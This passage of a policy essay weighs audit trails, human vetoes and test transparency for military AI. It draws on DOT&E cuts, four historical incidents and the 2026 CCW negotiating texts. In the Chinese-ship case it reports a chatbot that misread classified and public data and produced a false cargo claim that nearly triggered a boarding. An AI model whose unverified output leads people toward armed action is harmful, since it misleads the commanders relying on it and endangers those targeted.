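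A rival who fears an accident mainly needs to know how often a system acts without authorisation, whether it stays inside its assigned area, and what it does when it loses contact with its operator. A standard could limit disclosure to this kind of behaviour and leave out how well the software finds launchers, which such a rival doesn't need to know. That would remove much of the military disadvantage of disclosure, but not all of it. For example, if a state reveals that its drones fly home when jammed, its enemy learns that jamming will turn them back.

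### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

A state can disclose only the tests it has carried out. The United States, which had decades of test reports online, has recently cut both its testing staff and its publications.

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals such as the M16 rifle jamming in Vietnam, so that someone outside the armed services would judge whether weapons worked. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support. At the time, 106 of those posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth said a review had found redundant functions that the law did not require, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

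*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), puts the number of posts at 45 in January 2026, after a partial recovery. The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. The cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programmes had merged or finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled others.

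Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds details that matter for AI. The reorganisation abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, although new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office. By February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track weapons programmes. Staff told GAO auditors that they had taken on more programmes, often outside their expertise. GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, but did not identify a case of this.

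Robert Behler, who ran the office during the first Trump administration, doubted that 30 people could do its work, "especially the annual report", CBS News reported. The office still published the report in March 2026 and completed 28 system evaluations in the fiscal year. It lacked the data for a full assessment in ten of them because the systems were still in early testing or early use. The report also says that testing AI requires more expertise in software integration and data analysis, and that the gaps left by the workforce cuts will be studied.

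Hegseth defended faster procurement in general with the line "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This argument covers only the risks to American forces. It is reasonable for them, since soldiers with an imperfect weapon may be safer than soldiers still waiting for a better one, but a neighbour that a malfunction could harm shares the risk without getting the benefit.

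Congress has partly moved in the other direction. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes another provision that requires a department-wide framework for assessing AI, including performance standards and testing procedures. A fiscal 2027 bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would write the review of autonomous weapons into law, with requirements for testing and validation.

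India published an evaluation framework for trustworthy military AI in 2024, while China had not formalised comparable principles by late 2025, according to Mishra and colleagues. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) calls for mandatory testing in Britain and describes an August 2026 agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. This data could also make tests more realistic, but only if engineers keep some of it out of training, because a model's score on examples it has already seen proves little.

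### Does publishing help the enemy?

By July 31, 2026, the Pentagon had removed DOT&E's annual reports from its public website. It argued that adversaries could use AI to combine "disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross replied that the law requires an unclassified version for Congress and that Congress had always meant the public to see it.

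The Pentagon's concern is reasonable. A single line about a missing submarine target reveals little, but software could match 25 years of such lines with budgets, contracts and accident reports. But removing the old reports did little to fix this. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found them still on the same website on August 17, with only the links removed, and posted its own copies. Any competent intelligence service would have downloaded them years earlier, so secrecy can protect only new findings.

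Secrecy also hides failures from voters. In Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), Gabe Murphy of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense points to Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. Murphy expects its interceptors to do badly in realistic tests. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a government is withholding results to keep enemies from learning of a weakness or to avoid embarrassment before its legislature.

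States can avoid much of the problem by sharing their test methods but not their results. Regan and Davidovic propose that states publish general information about how they assess military AI and leave out the technical features of particular systems, as the United States already does with its legal reviews of weapons. This kind of disclosure falls on the lower levels of the ladder, where the Pentagon's objection is much weaker. A state that discloses only that it tests with smoke, jamming and tired crews gives an enemy no results to compile with software.

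Publishing test methods can still reveal possible weaknesses by omission. If a long list of test conditions leaves out jamming, an enemy may try it. A contractor could also tune a system to pass a published test. To prevent both, a state could name broad types of conditions and keep the specific clips and scenarios secret. The harder problem is that a rival who knows only the methods learns that testers looked for a fault, but not whether they found it. The state could add that the version in service met the published criteria, which would disclose very little, but the rival would have to trust that statement.

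### Sharing practices, test methods and failure reports

Regan and Davidovic also want states to agree on common definitions and to exchange advice on keeping a system within set limits and shutting it down safely when it exceeds them. They acknowledge that such advice could make an adversary's weapons more reliable. A government that mainly fears an accident still benefits from sharing it, because a rival's drone that shuts down properly is less likely to start a fight, but a government that expects to fight that rival anyway will be less willing to share.

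An agreed test method would go further than an exchange of advice. It would define what counts as a trial (for example, a whole flight rather than a clip of one), what counts as a failure, how many trials must include jamming or bad weather, and which changes to a model require the count of trials to start again. Two states could then compare failure rates, such as "below 1 in 1,000", without exchanging footage. They would have to revise the method regularly, because developers get better at passing any test that stays the same.

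Failure reports have an advantage over both, because they describe what went wrong in conditions that testers may never have considered. The Senate committee's bill would create a central Pentagon repository for incidents. States could exchange shortened versions of such reports. One might explain that a ship-recognition model had marked fishing boats as attack craft in heavy rain, and describe how its engineers had responded. Other navies with similar sensors could then check their own models for the same error.

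Most governments would want to fix a fault before reporting it. But retraining a neural network may only make the fault rarer, so the report could point an enemy to a weakness that still exists. A state that reported its faults would also look more accident-prone than one that reported nothing, which gives each state a reason to wait for others to report first.

Disclosure may be easier to start with commercial components. As Regan and Davidovic observe, private companies do much of the most advanced AI work, and militaries build the products into larger systems. A company that found a dangerous fault in an image-recognition model could warn every military customer at once without any government having to reveal which of its weapons used the model.

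## Whether the three measures reduce miscalculation

The argument's second premise requires that audit trails, human veto authority and test transparency reduce miscalculation, which they could do in four ways. They could prevent a wrong act, for example if a company warns of a faulty image-recognition model and a navy fixes its own copy before anything goes wrong. They could also give leaders time to check what they believe, reassure a rival before any incident, or explain an accident afterwards so that the rival does not retaliate for something nobody ordered.

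| Route | Audit trail | Human veto | Test transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a wrong act | Shows a reviewer where a claim came from | Main purpose | Indirect: a duty to disclose tests gives states a reason to run them |
| Gain time | Makes checking faster | Allows a pause, if the enemy does | None |
| Reassure a rival beforehand | Only if the rival expects to see the record | Weak, since outsiders can't see a veto | Main purpose |
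| Explain an accident | Main purpose | Can make an accident harder to believe | Makes a malfunction more plausible if the fault was already known |

A human veto could prevent accidental strikes but make it harder to convince a rival that a remaining one was an accident. Suppose that of ten strikes by autonomous weapons across a border, seven would be accidents and three deliberate. A good veto stops six of the accidents and none of the deliberate strikes. Four strikes are plainly better than ten, but the deliberate share rises from three in ten to three in four, so a rival that sees a strike has more reason to treat it as an attack. A government that has promised human approval for every strike will also struggle to blame the software. The better the veto works, the more a state needs a convincing record to show that a strike was accidental.

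Four incidents give some idea of how the measures might work in practice. They cannot be used to estimate how often the measures would succeed, because only the most recent involved modern AI and all four became public.

### Iran Air 655: a record that contradicted the crew

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. Some of them reported that it was descending towards the ship, though its combat system recorded the airliner climbing the whole time. About seven minutes after take-off, the captain, Will Rogers, ordered two missiles fired at it, killing all 290 people on board.

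A rule requiring a human veto would have changed nothing, because Rogers already had the stronger power of approval. He had minutes to decide, during another fight, and his crew gave him wrong information. The large screens in front of him did not show altitude, so someone had to read the numbers off a smaller display and notice whether they were rising or falling. Tests with crews under stress might have exposed this weakness, but the benefit would have come from the testing itself. Telling Iran about the tests would not have saved the passengers.

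The recordings were mostly useful after the attack. That day, the Pentagon told reporters that the aircraft had been descending and outside the commercial air corridor. Both statements were false, and the navy corrected them in an investigation report released in August. If officials had been required to check the data before describing the flight, they probably wouldn't have given a false account. The correction was fairly credible because it embarrassed the navy.

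It did little to change minds in Tehran, where leaders continued to call the attack deliberate. It also came too late to affect the war, because Iran had already accepted a UN ceasefire with Iraq in July. Some historians think Iran did so partly because its leaders took the attack as a sign that the United States was joining the war on Iraq's side. If they are right, a miscalculation helped to end the war, which suggests that correcting false beliefs usually makes rivals safer but not always.

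### Korean Air Lines 007: a record that one side hid

On September 1, 1983, a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 flying from Anchorage to Seoul strayed far off course and crossed Soviet territory. A Soviet fighter shot it down near the island of Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. The Soviet government first denied knowing what had happened to the plane, then said it had been on an American spy mission. The US government accused the Soviet Union of knowingly massacring civilians, although some American intelligence analysts soon concluded that Soviet air defence had mistaken the airliner for a reconnaissance aircraft.

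The Soviet navy recovered the airliner's flight recorders that autumn. In December, the defence minister and the head of the KGB advised the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, to keep the find secret, partly because Western governments could use the data to support their own version of events. Soviet ships kept pretending to search. Russia handed the tapes to the UN's civil aviation agency only in January 1993, and the agency's investigators concluded that the crew had probably not noticed that the autopilot was not following the planned route.

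The recorders' data was excellent, but it did nothing to calm the crisis because one government had it and no other government knew. A government's silence about a record looks suspicious only to those who know the record exists. If states had to deposit a hash soon after an incident, they would at least reveal that they had data. These recorders belonged to the other side, so a standard would also need to cover the other side's data in a state's possession.

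The United States released its evidence selectively too. Within a week it played intercepted recordings of the Soviet pilot at the UN Security Council. Days later it had to correct its transcript, which had not mentioned that the pilot fired bursts from his cannon before the missile attack.

Soviet commanders could have held their fire, but the airliner was about to leave Soviet airspace, and the authorities had punished officers in the region that spring for failing to stop American navy planes. The pilot later said he had seen rows of windows and had not mentioned them to ground controllers. The people who could have vetoed the attack therefore had little time, poor information and good reason to fear using the veto. Test transparency would have been irrelevant, since no machine picked the target. In 1985 the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to link their air traffic controllers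 directly, which was a modest step but one of the more useful responses.

### The BrahMos launch: a record that the neighbour never saw

On March 9, 2022, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It was unarmed and hurt nobody. Pakistan's armed forces announced the intrusion the next day. On March 11, India said a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused an accidental firing.

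Pakistan demanded a joint inquiry and asked India, among other things, how it guards against accidental launches, whether the missile could destroy itself in flight and why India had not called at once. India refused and held its own inquiry. In August its air force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures, and Pakistan called the findings inadequate.

An approval rule could not have stopped this launch, because nobody proposed launching the missile. A command to destroy the missile in flight might have stopped it, if the missile could receive such a command and somebody had sent it within a few minutes. Disclosing the missile's test results would not have helped, since the missile apparently flew well and the mistakes happened on the ground.

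A shared audit trail would have been more useful. India evidently had enough evidence to dismiss three officers, but Pakistan had to take the result on trust. India could have let a trusted intermediary examine the times, the state of the launcher and the absence of a firing order. However, launcher data can also reveal how quickly a force can fire, which gives a government good reason to refuse. Sharma and Vishnoi want India to lead the campaign for these rules, but India refused a milder version of what it would be asking of others.

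The danger was greatest during the two days before India explained itself. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile in return, then held back because its first assessment suggested that something had gone wrong. A phone call within ten minutes would have reduced the danger more than any log. An accident was also easier to believe because the two countries were not in a crisis and a single unarmed missile would be an unlikely way to start a war. In May 2025, when India was deliberately firing missiles at Pakistani air bases, Pakistan would have had much less reason to believe that a launch was accidental.

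### The Chinese ship: an error caught just in time

In the fourth case, somebody stopped the interception of a ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported on CNN on September 18 that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board it, and military aircraft were already in the air.

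Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays that an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format for intelligence reports, so the false report looked like any other to its readers.

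CNN reports that officials discovered the error "only just before the planned operation", when they "dug deeper into the report". They found that the analyst had used AI to help produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. CNN does not explain what made them look again or what they checked the claim against, and Keating also notes that it is unclear how the error came to light. This matters because if a mandatory check caught the error, it would probably catch the next one, whereas a single suspicious officer might be absent next time.

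The story rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify the ship's cargo or destination. It is unknown whether China would have answered a boarding with force, but a boarding based on false evidence is the kind of miscalculation the measures are supposed to prevent.

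The case is good evidence for a human veto, because people had the authority and, barely, the time to call off the operation. It also suggests checking earlier, which could mean requiring a second analyst to trace every AI-generated claim to its source before anyone circulates it. An audit trail would help prevent the act here as well as explain it, since a label on the central claim ("chatbot output, unconfirmed") might have stopped the report on the first day. According to Schuler, CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence services use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

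Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and used to be an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on. Internal tests of how often the chatbot misread cargo documents might have led commanders to restrict its use, even if China never saw the results.

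If the boarding had gone ahead, a sealed log could have shown that American officers honestly believed the ship carried nuclear components, but not that the boarding was an accident, because they would have ordered it deliberately. The log would also have contained signals intelligence, which the United States would have been very reluctant to release, especially to China.

The Chinese public might not have been receptive anyway. The state newspaper 环球时报 (Global Times) reported in *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026) that many social media users thought the American military was blaming AI for its own failures. The article mentioned two earlier examples of bad intelligence, the bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan and the false claims about weapons of mass destruction before the invasion of Iraq.

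### When a record should change a rival's mind

A rival has good reason to ignore a record that a guilty government could have produced just as easily as an innocent one. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, how much a record should change the rival's belief depends on how much more likely an innocent government is to produce it than a guilty one.

Suppose an autonomous drone sinks a patrol boat. The boat's government thinks there is a 30% chance that the strike was deliberate. If it was an accident, the drone's owner releases a record that clears it with probability 0.9. The other 10% of the time it stays silent, perhaps to protect secrets. If the strike was deliberate, the owner manages to produce a similar record with probability *q*. After a release, the chance that the strike was deliberate is:

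0.3*q* / (0.3*q* + 0.7 × 0.9)

In a hypothetical set of 100 such incidents, 30 are deliberate and 70 are accidents. The owners release a record after 63 of the accidents. If *q* is 0.1, deliberate attackers also produce a record in 3 of their 30 cases, so 3 of the 66 released records, or about 4.5%, come from attackers. Of the 34 owners who stay silent, 27, or about 79%, attacked deliberately.

| Chance that a deliberate attacker can produce a clearing record (*q*) | Belief that the strike was deliberate, after release | After silence |
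|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 79% |

When *q* is 0.9, the record gives the rival no reason to change its beliefs. Hashes deposited within minutes of an attack can lower *q* by making forgery harder. They help less if an attacker can stage the accident, for instance by loosening a drone's limits until it is likely to fire on something. The log would then be accurate and still contain no order to strike, so investigators would have to find out who changed the settings and when.

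Withholding a record raises so much suspicion in the last row because innocent owners nearly always release theirs. If secrecy led them to release a record only half the time, withholding one would raise the rival's suspicion to just 44%. A treaty that obliged states to disclose could therefore make withholding a record incriminating. Without that duty, a guilty government can withhold its record and pass for an innocent one that is merely secretive.

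However, if silence is incriminating, a government may retaliate for an accident. Suppose the boat's government will retaliate whenever it thinks a strike was more likely deliberate than not. Without a duty to disclose, it would put the probability of a deliberate strike at 30% and do nothing. With the duty, and *q* at 0.1, it retaliates in all 34 cases of silence per 100 incidents, including 7 accidents that would otherwise have led to no retaliation.

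The duty to disclose helps more if the government starts out more suspicious. If it initially sees a 60% chance that an incident was deliberate, then without the duty it retaliates every time, including after all 40 accidents. With the duty, a released record lowers that estimate to about 14%, so the government retaliates needlessly only after the 4 accidents whose owners stay silent. Six deliberate attackers also escape retaliation by releasing forged records, but this harm is probably smaller than the benefit. The duty is therefore most valuable in a crisis, when suspicion is already high. In quiet times it may do harm unless states also accept a partial release or an inspection by an intermediary as an adequate response.

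Real governments don't calculate like this, and the probabilities are invented. The Iranian leaders who dismissed the findings on flight 655 may have been so sure of American hostility that no record could have persuaded them. A government that starts out 99% sure would still be about 92% sure after a release with *q* at 0.1.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The best precedent for reducing this kind of danger is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. It relied on rules for how crews should behave when they met, not on records or tests. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft had regularly harassed each other, and some had collided. The agreement required ships to stay clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at each other.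 Each side was to warn of dangerous exercises on the high seas, normally three to five days ahead. Officers from both navies met every year to review incidents and complaints.

By one often-repeated count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 soon after the agreement. Relations between the two countries were also improving at the time, so the agreement can't account for the whole decline. It remained in force when relations were much worse in the early 1980s, and the navies kept holding their annual meetings.

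The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union had clear limits. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to sail through its territorial waters. No agreement on seamanship could have settled that dispute. The agreement was useful in encounters that neither government wanted to turn into a fight, and the three measures can at most help in the same kind of case.

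The agreement probably worked because it dealt with conduct that the other crew could see. An American captain could see a Soviet gun turret turning towards his ship without knowing the Soviet captain's orders or how the Soviet navy trained its gunners. The agreement also did not require either navy to give up ships or weapons.

### Proposals for autonomous systems

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The agreement would set rules for how autonomous vehicles behave around other countries' forces. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking vehicles that operate autonomously, keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas and sharing information about testing.

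Engineers can program an uncrewed boat to follow a rule of behaviour, such as keeping 500 metres from foreign warships, which removes the risk that a captain will forget the rule or break it to show off. But an opponent who knows the rule can exploit it, for example by using a few small vessels to herd the boat out of a strait. The 1972 agreement left such cases to the captain's judgement. An autonomous boat may lack that judgement, so a person should be able to take control.

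The three measures would be more useful inside an agreement of this kind than alone. Officers could compare logs at the annual meeting, someone with veto authority could answer the radio and stop the boat, and disclosed tests would show that the boat still follows the 500-metre rule when the navigation signal fails. The rival could also see much of the result by watching how far away the boat stays.

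Later proposals cover more than vehicles. In 2023, Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues published *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop organised by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. Its six measures include crisis hotlines, the sharing of incident reports and ways to mark AI-generated content. Among the four incidents, a hotline would have helped most after the BrahMos launch, and marking AI-generated content would have helped most before the attempted boarding. Neither measure requires a state to disclose how well its weapons work.

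Progress between the United States and China is slow. CNAS (2026) wrote in May that China had raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Presidents Trump and Xi met the previous October, but that no follow-on discussions had taken place. It recommended moving talks about AI in nuclear operations to experts at the working level. Later that month the two presidents agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. This does not commit either military to anything, but an incident agreement would have to start with something like this dialogue.

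### Records that arrive after the crisis

Critics can fairly object that none of the four incidents produced a shared record in time to be useful. The American findings on flight 655 took almost seven weeks, the Indian inquiry took five months and the Korean recorders took more than nine years, whereas two drones can start a fight in seconds.

A state can avoid part of the delay by releasing a few facts within hours, such as the time of firing, the software version and whether an officer gave an order, and depositing hashes of everything else. The prospect of a trustworthy record can also help before anyone has read it. A president under pressure to retaliate could tell the public that the facts will be available on a set date, which is easier to defend than doing nothing.

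Records that come too late to stop one incident can still prevent the next. Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that after the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir upgraded Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. But no record can help during the first minutes of a clash, when stability depends on the human veto, the rules of behaviour and a working hotline.

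### Waiting while the enemy shoots

A human veto takes time, and a force that waits for people may lose to one that doesn't. This is a serious objection to the veto for some weapons. Suppose a warship's radar first detects an incoming missile 30 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in 100 seconds, and a 20-second veto window takes up a fifth of that time. At 1,000 metres a second, about the speed of a BrahMos, it arrives in 30 seconds, and the same window takes up two-thirds.

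A standard could deal with this by exempting defence against missiles in flight and keeping human approval for attacks on ships, crewed aircraft and targets on land. A mistaken interception can still be a disaster, as in the Vincennes case, so the exemption would need strict limits on which objects the system may engage. Some cases would also remain difficult. If a swarm of drones attacks a base, the defenders may want to destroy the ship that launched them before it can launch more, without waiting for human approval.

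People using decision-support systems rarely face such deadlines. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers about 670 kilometres in a day, so the forces tracking the Chinese vessel could almost certainly have waited several hours for someone to recheck the manifest. In cases like this, the organisation's own schedule creates most of the time pressure.

Speed can also escalate a crisis, a risk the objection leaves out. An article from China-US Focus warns that AI-enabled decisions and strikes could intensify exchanges between American and Chinese forces. Without effective communication and crisis management, a high-speed battlefield could escape the control of human commanders or even "seduce" them, and an isolated incident could quickly become a confrontation. Removing the veto to avoid losing a fight may therefore draw a military into more fights. Keeping the veto is easier to accept if the other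 side keeps it too, but neither side can easily tell whether the other's drones actually wait for human permission.

### Reassurance that goes too far

Disclosure could make people trust a system more than it deserves. The West Point cadets deferred more to an adviser described as well tested, which is some direct evidence of this. A rival's officers might react the same way to a published failure rate, and might then relax their precautions around foreign drones or field a similar system sooner than they should.

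The risk of overconfidence is greatest when a state publishes a single good number. Readers have less reason to be overconfident if the state also discloses the conditions it did not test and the failures it found. If a state reports that its drone fails once in 1,000 flights in clear weather and has never been tested in smoke, a neighbouring state should be more careful when there is smoke. It would be safer still for the neighbour to keep its own precautions whatever the results, because a state planning a deliberate attack could also publish reassuring ones.

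### Ambiguity as a deterrent

Some governments benefit when a rival cannot predict how their forces will act. Schelling called one way of exploiting this "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state frightens an opponent by creating a risk of disaster that it does not fully control. An autonomous minefield or a swarm with unclear rules of engagement might keep an enemy away because nobody is sure what it will do. If the state that owned it announced that a human must approve every shot, the enemy might probe the defences or try to cut the link between the human and the weapons.

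This argument is strongest for a weak state facing a much larger neighbour. Such a state may reasonably fear that detailed disclosure would help the neighbour more than it would help prevent accidents.

Deterrence requires the enemy to believe that an attack will bring a response, but it gains nothing if a peaceful patrol brings the same response. A state can stay vague about how many weapons it has, where they are and how hard it would hit back, while making clear that its weapons won't fire on ships in a particular sea lane. The two kinds of information sometimes overlap, as with drones that turn back when jammed, so the state can't avoid giving up some ambiguity. Ambiguity also works only if the other side backs away. In RAND's wargame, players used autonomy to signal resolve and still escalated without intending to.

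Ambiguity also lets a state harass its neighbours and deny it by blaming a software fault each time, a use that governments are less likely to defend in public. A duty to disclose would take away that excuse, so the states whose reported accidents are most suspicious have the most reason to stay out of any agreement.

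## What states have accepted and removed in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

A reluctant state can weaken an agreement's text during negotiations instead of staying out, as the United States and Russia did in 2026 in the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Those talks are the best available test of whether states can agree on the three measures, which is half of the argument's third premise. Governments spent three years on one text, and comparing its versions shows which parts of the measures they would accept and how firmly they would word them.

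### The mandate and the consensus rule

The talks take place under the CCW, which has 128 parties. In 2023 the parties told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", a mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An "instrument" could be a treaty, a political declaration or something in between, so governments that wanted a treaty and those that opposed one could work on the same draft. But the mandate gave the group no power to create obligations.

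The group also had to work by consensus, so any party could block a decision. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* blames this rule for the slow progress of the talks. A government that dislikes a clause can withhold its agreement until the others drop it. The others then have to decide whether a weaker text is better than none. The rule therefore favours governments that would be content with no text.

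The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text", a draft that he revised between rounds of talks. Much of the argument was about whether to use "should", "shall" or "must". "Should" makes a recommendation, while "shall" is treaty language and creates a duty. "Must" was the compromise for duties that states had under existing law. Almost everything in the three measures would be new, so from the start it was likely to be worded as a recommendation.

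### The rolling text of December 2025

Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists several 2025 drafts of the rolling text, including one dated May 12. In September 2025, 42 states called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. The chair still revised it, and *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes what changed between May and December.

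In May, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was in the part of the text about existing law. The chair later moved it to the part about measures specific to autonomous weapons, which was the most important change for the human veto. The move made the text tidier, but it also made it easier to argue that the law does not yet require human control.

Some observers at the talks complained that the December version lacked previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. They also objected that it merely recommended legal reviews, testing and training.

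The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, comes closest to a human veto in a clause on deactivating weapons. States "should" ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A drone that blows itself up after two hours would therefore satisfy the clause even if nobody could stop it before then. Other clauses recommend limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and recommend that a weapon be unable to change its mission significantly without human intervention. A commander would set most of these limits before launch. No clause covers how long an operator needs to judge a target or what information the operator should have.

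On testing, states "should" make sure they understand a weapon's capabilities and limits, partly through tests that include realistic simulations. They do not have to disclose the results. The text mentions disclosure only for legal reviews, where it encourages states to exchange practices voluntarily, "bearing in mind national security considerations" and commercial secrecy. A government could comply by explaining how its lawyers organise their work, without revealing anything to other states about how the weapon behaves.

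The December text does not require states to keep logs, but under it they "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of international humanitarian law. A state that took this duty seriously would probably keep good records, since its investigators would need them. The mechanism is internal, however, so no other state would have a right to see the findings. The clause is also poorly suited to preventing miscalculation, because humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict. If an autonomous boat rammed a rival's patrol ship in peacetime, the collision could start a war without violating that law.

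### Traceability returns

In March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The delegation argued that existing law does not require a fixed standard of control and that such a standard could needlessly restrict legitimate military capabilities. The American wording would not have required a veto, because an officer could show good-faith care when launching a weapon that nobody could recall.

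The text became stronger in other respects. At the March session, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argued that people cannot adequately understand a weapon's effects unless the weapon is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A draft report the chair circulated on July 7 included all four requirements. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep them, along with a clause on testing in "realistic and variable operational environments".

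Human Rights Watch, an international advocacy organisation, also supported the draft. In its statement to the meeting on September 1, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty said it was important to preserve the provisions on traceability and explainability, and also wanted to keep the ability to deactivate a weapon.

On September 3, with a day and a half left, the chair presented a revised draft. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, records his reasons for each change. Some delegations had objected that words such as "traceable" were not agreed terms in humanitarian law and meant different things to different governments. The chair kept the terms because many other delegations valued them, and he added an explanation of what each required.

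That was a reasonable answer to a real problem, as the differences between NATO's and the Pentagon's principles show.

He deleted a paragraph against making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that could not comply with the law, because neither "shall" nor "should" was suitable. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and "should" would have turned an existing obligation into advice. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but were willing to continue.

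Most delegations that spoke were ready, or nearly ready, to accept the revised draft. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. The American delegate also responded favorably, and described the remaining work as "a technical exercise" to ensure that the text stated legal rules accurately and made clear which provisions were not legal rules.

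### The last day

The exercise lasted nearly 15 hours, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Citing documents and three people familiar with the discussions, the Post reported that the UN switched off its cameras, officials asked civil society observers to leave, and American and Russian diplomats went through the text. The two delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had.

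According to the Post, the two delegations removed wording that required autonomous weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The American and Russian foreign ministries and the UN did not respond to the newspaper's questions. Austria's public comments the following week broadly support this account. Its delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

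The chair formally stopped the clock on September 4, and the group adopted its report early on September 5. Human Rights Watch reported that traceability and explainability had also been removed, along with references to the design and development of weapons. It blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening widely supported provisions.

The table shows what happened to each measure. A dash means that the measure did not appear.

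| Measure | December 18, 2025 | Draft debated in early September 2026 | Report adopted on September 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit trail: traceability | – | Included, with explainability | Deleted |
| Audit trail: accountability for incidents | "Must" investigate internally | Measures to promote accountability | Measures on responsibility and accountability |
| Human veto: deactivation | "Should", with self-destruction as an alternative | Included | Not among the reported deletions |
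| Human veto: review of targets | "Should" ensure that a human assesses legal obligations | Human review of AI-identified targets before an attack | Review deleted, but human judgement and control still required |
| Test transparency: testing | "Should", with realistic simulation | Included, in realistic and variable conditions | People must be able to understand a weapon's effects |
| Test transparency: legal reviews | "Should", with voluntary exchange of practices | Included | "Must", but see below |

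The paragraph on legal reviews seems to be the only one in which a verb became stronger. On the afternoon of September 4, Turkey read out a list of paragraphs worded with "must", which included the one on legal reviews, according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey said it understood each "must" to apply only to the extent of a state's existing obligations. On that reading, the paragraph adds no duty to review weapons for states outside Additional Protocol I, such as Turkey, India, Israel and the United States. Turkey also said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Its list, which it did not present as complete, did not include the paragraph with the practical measures for human control.

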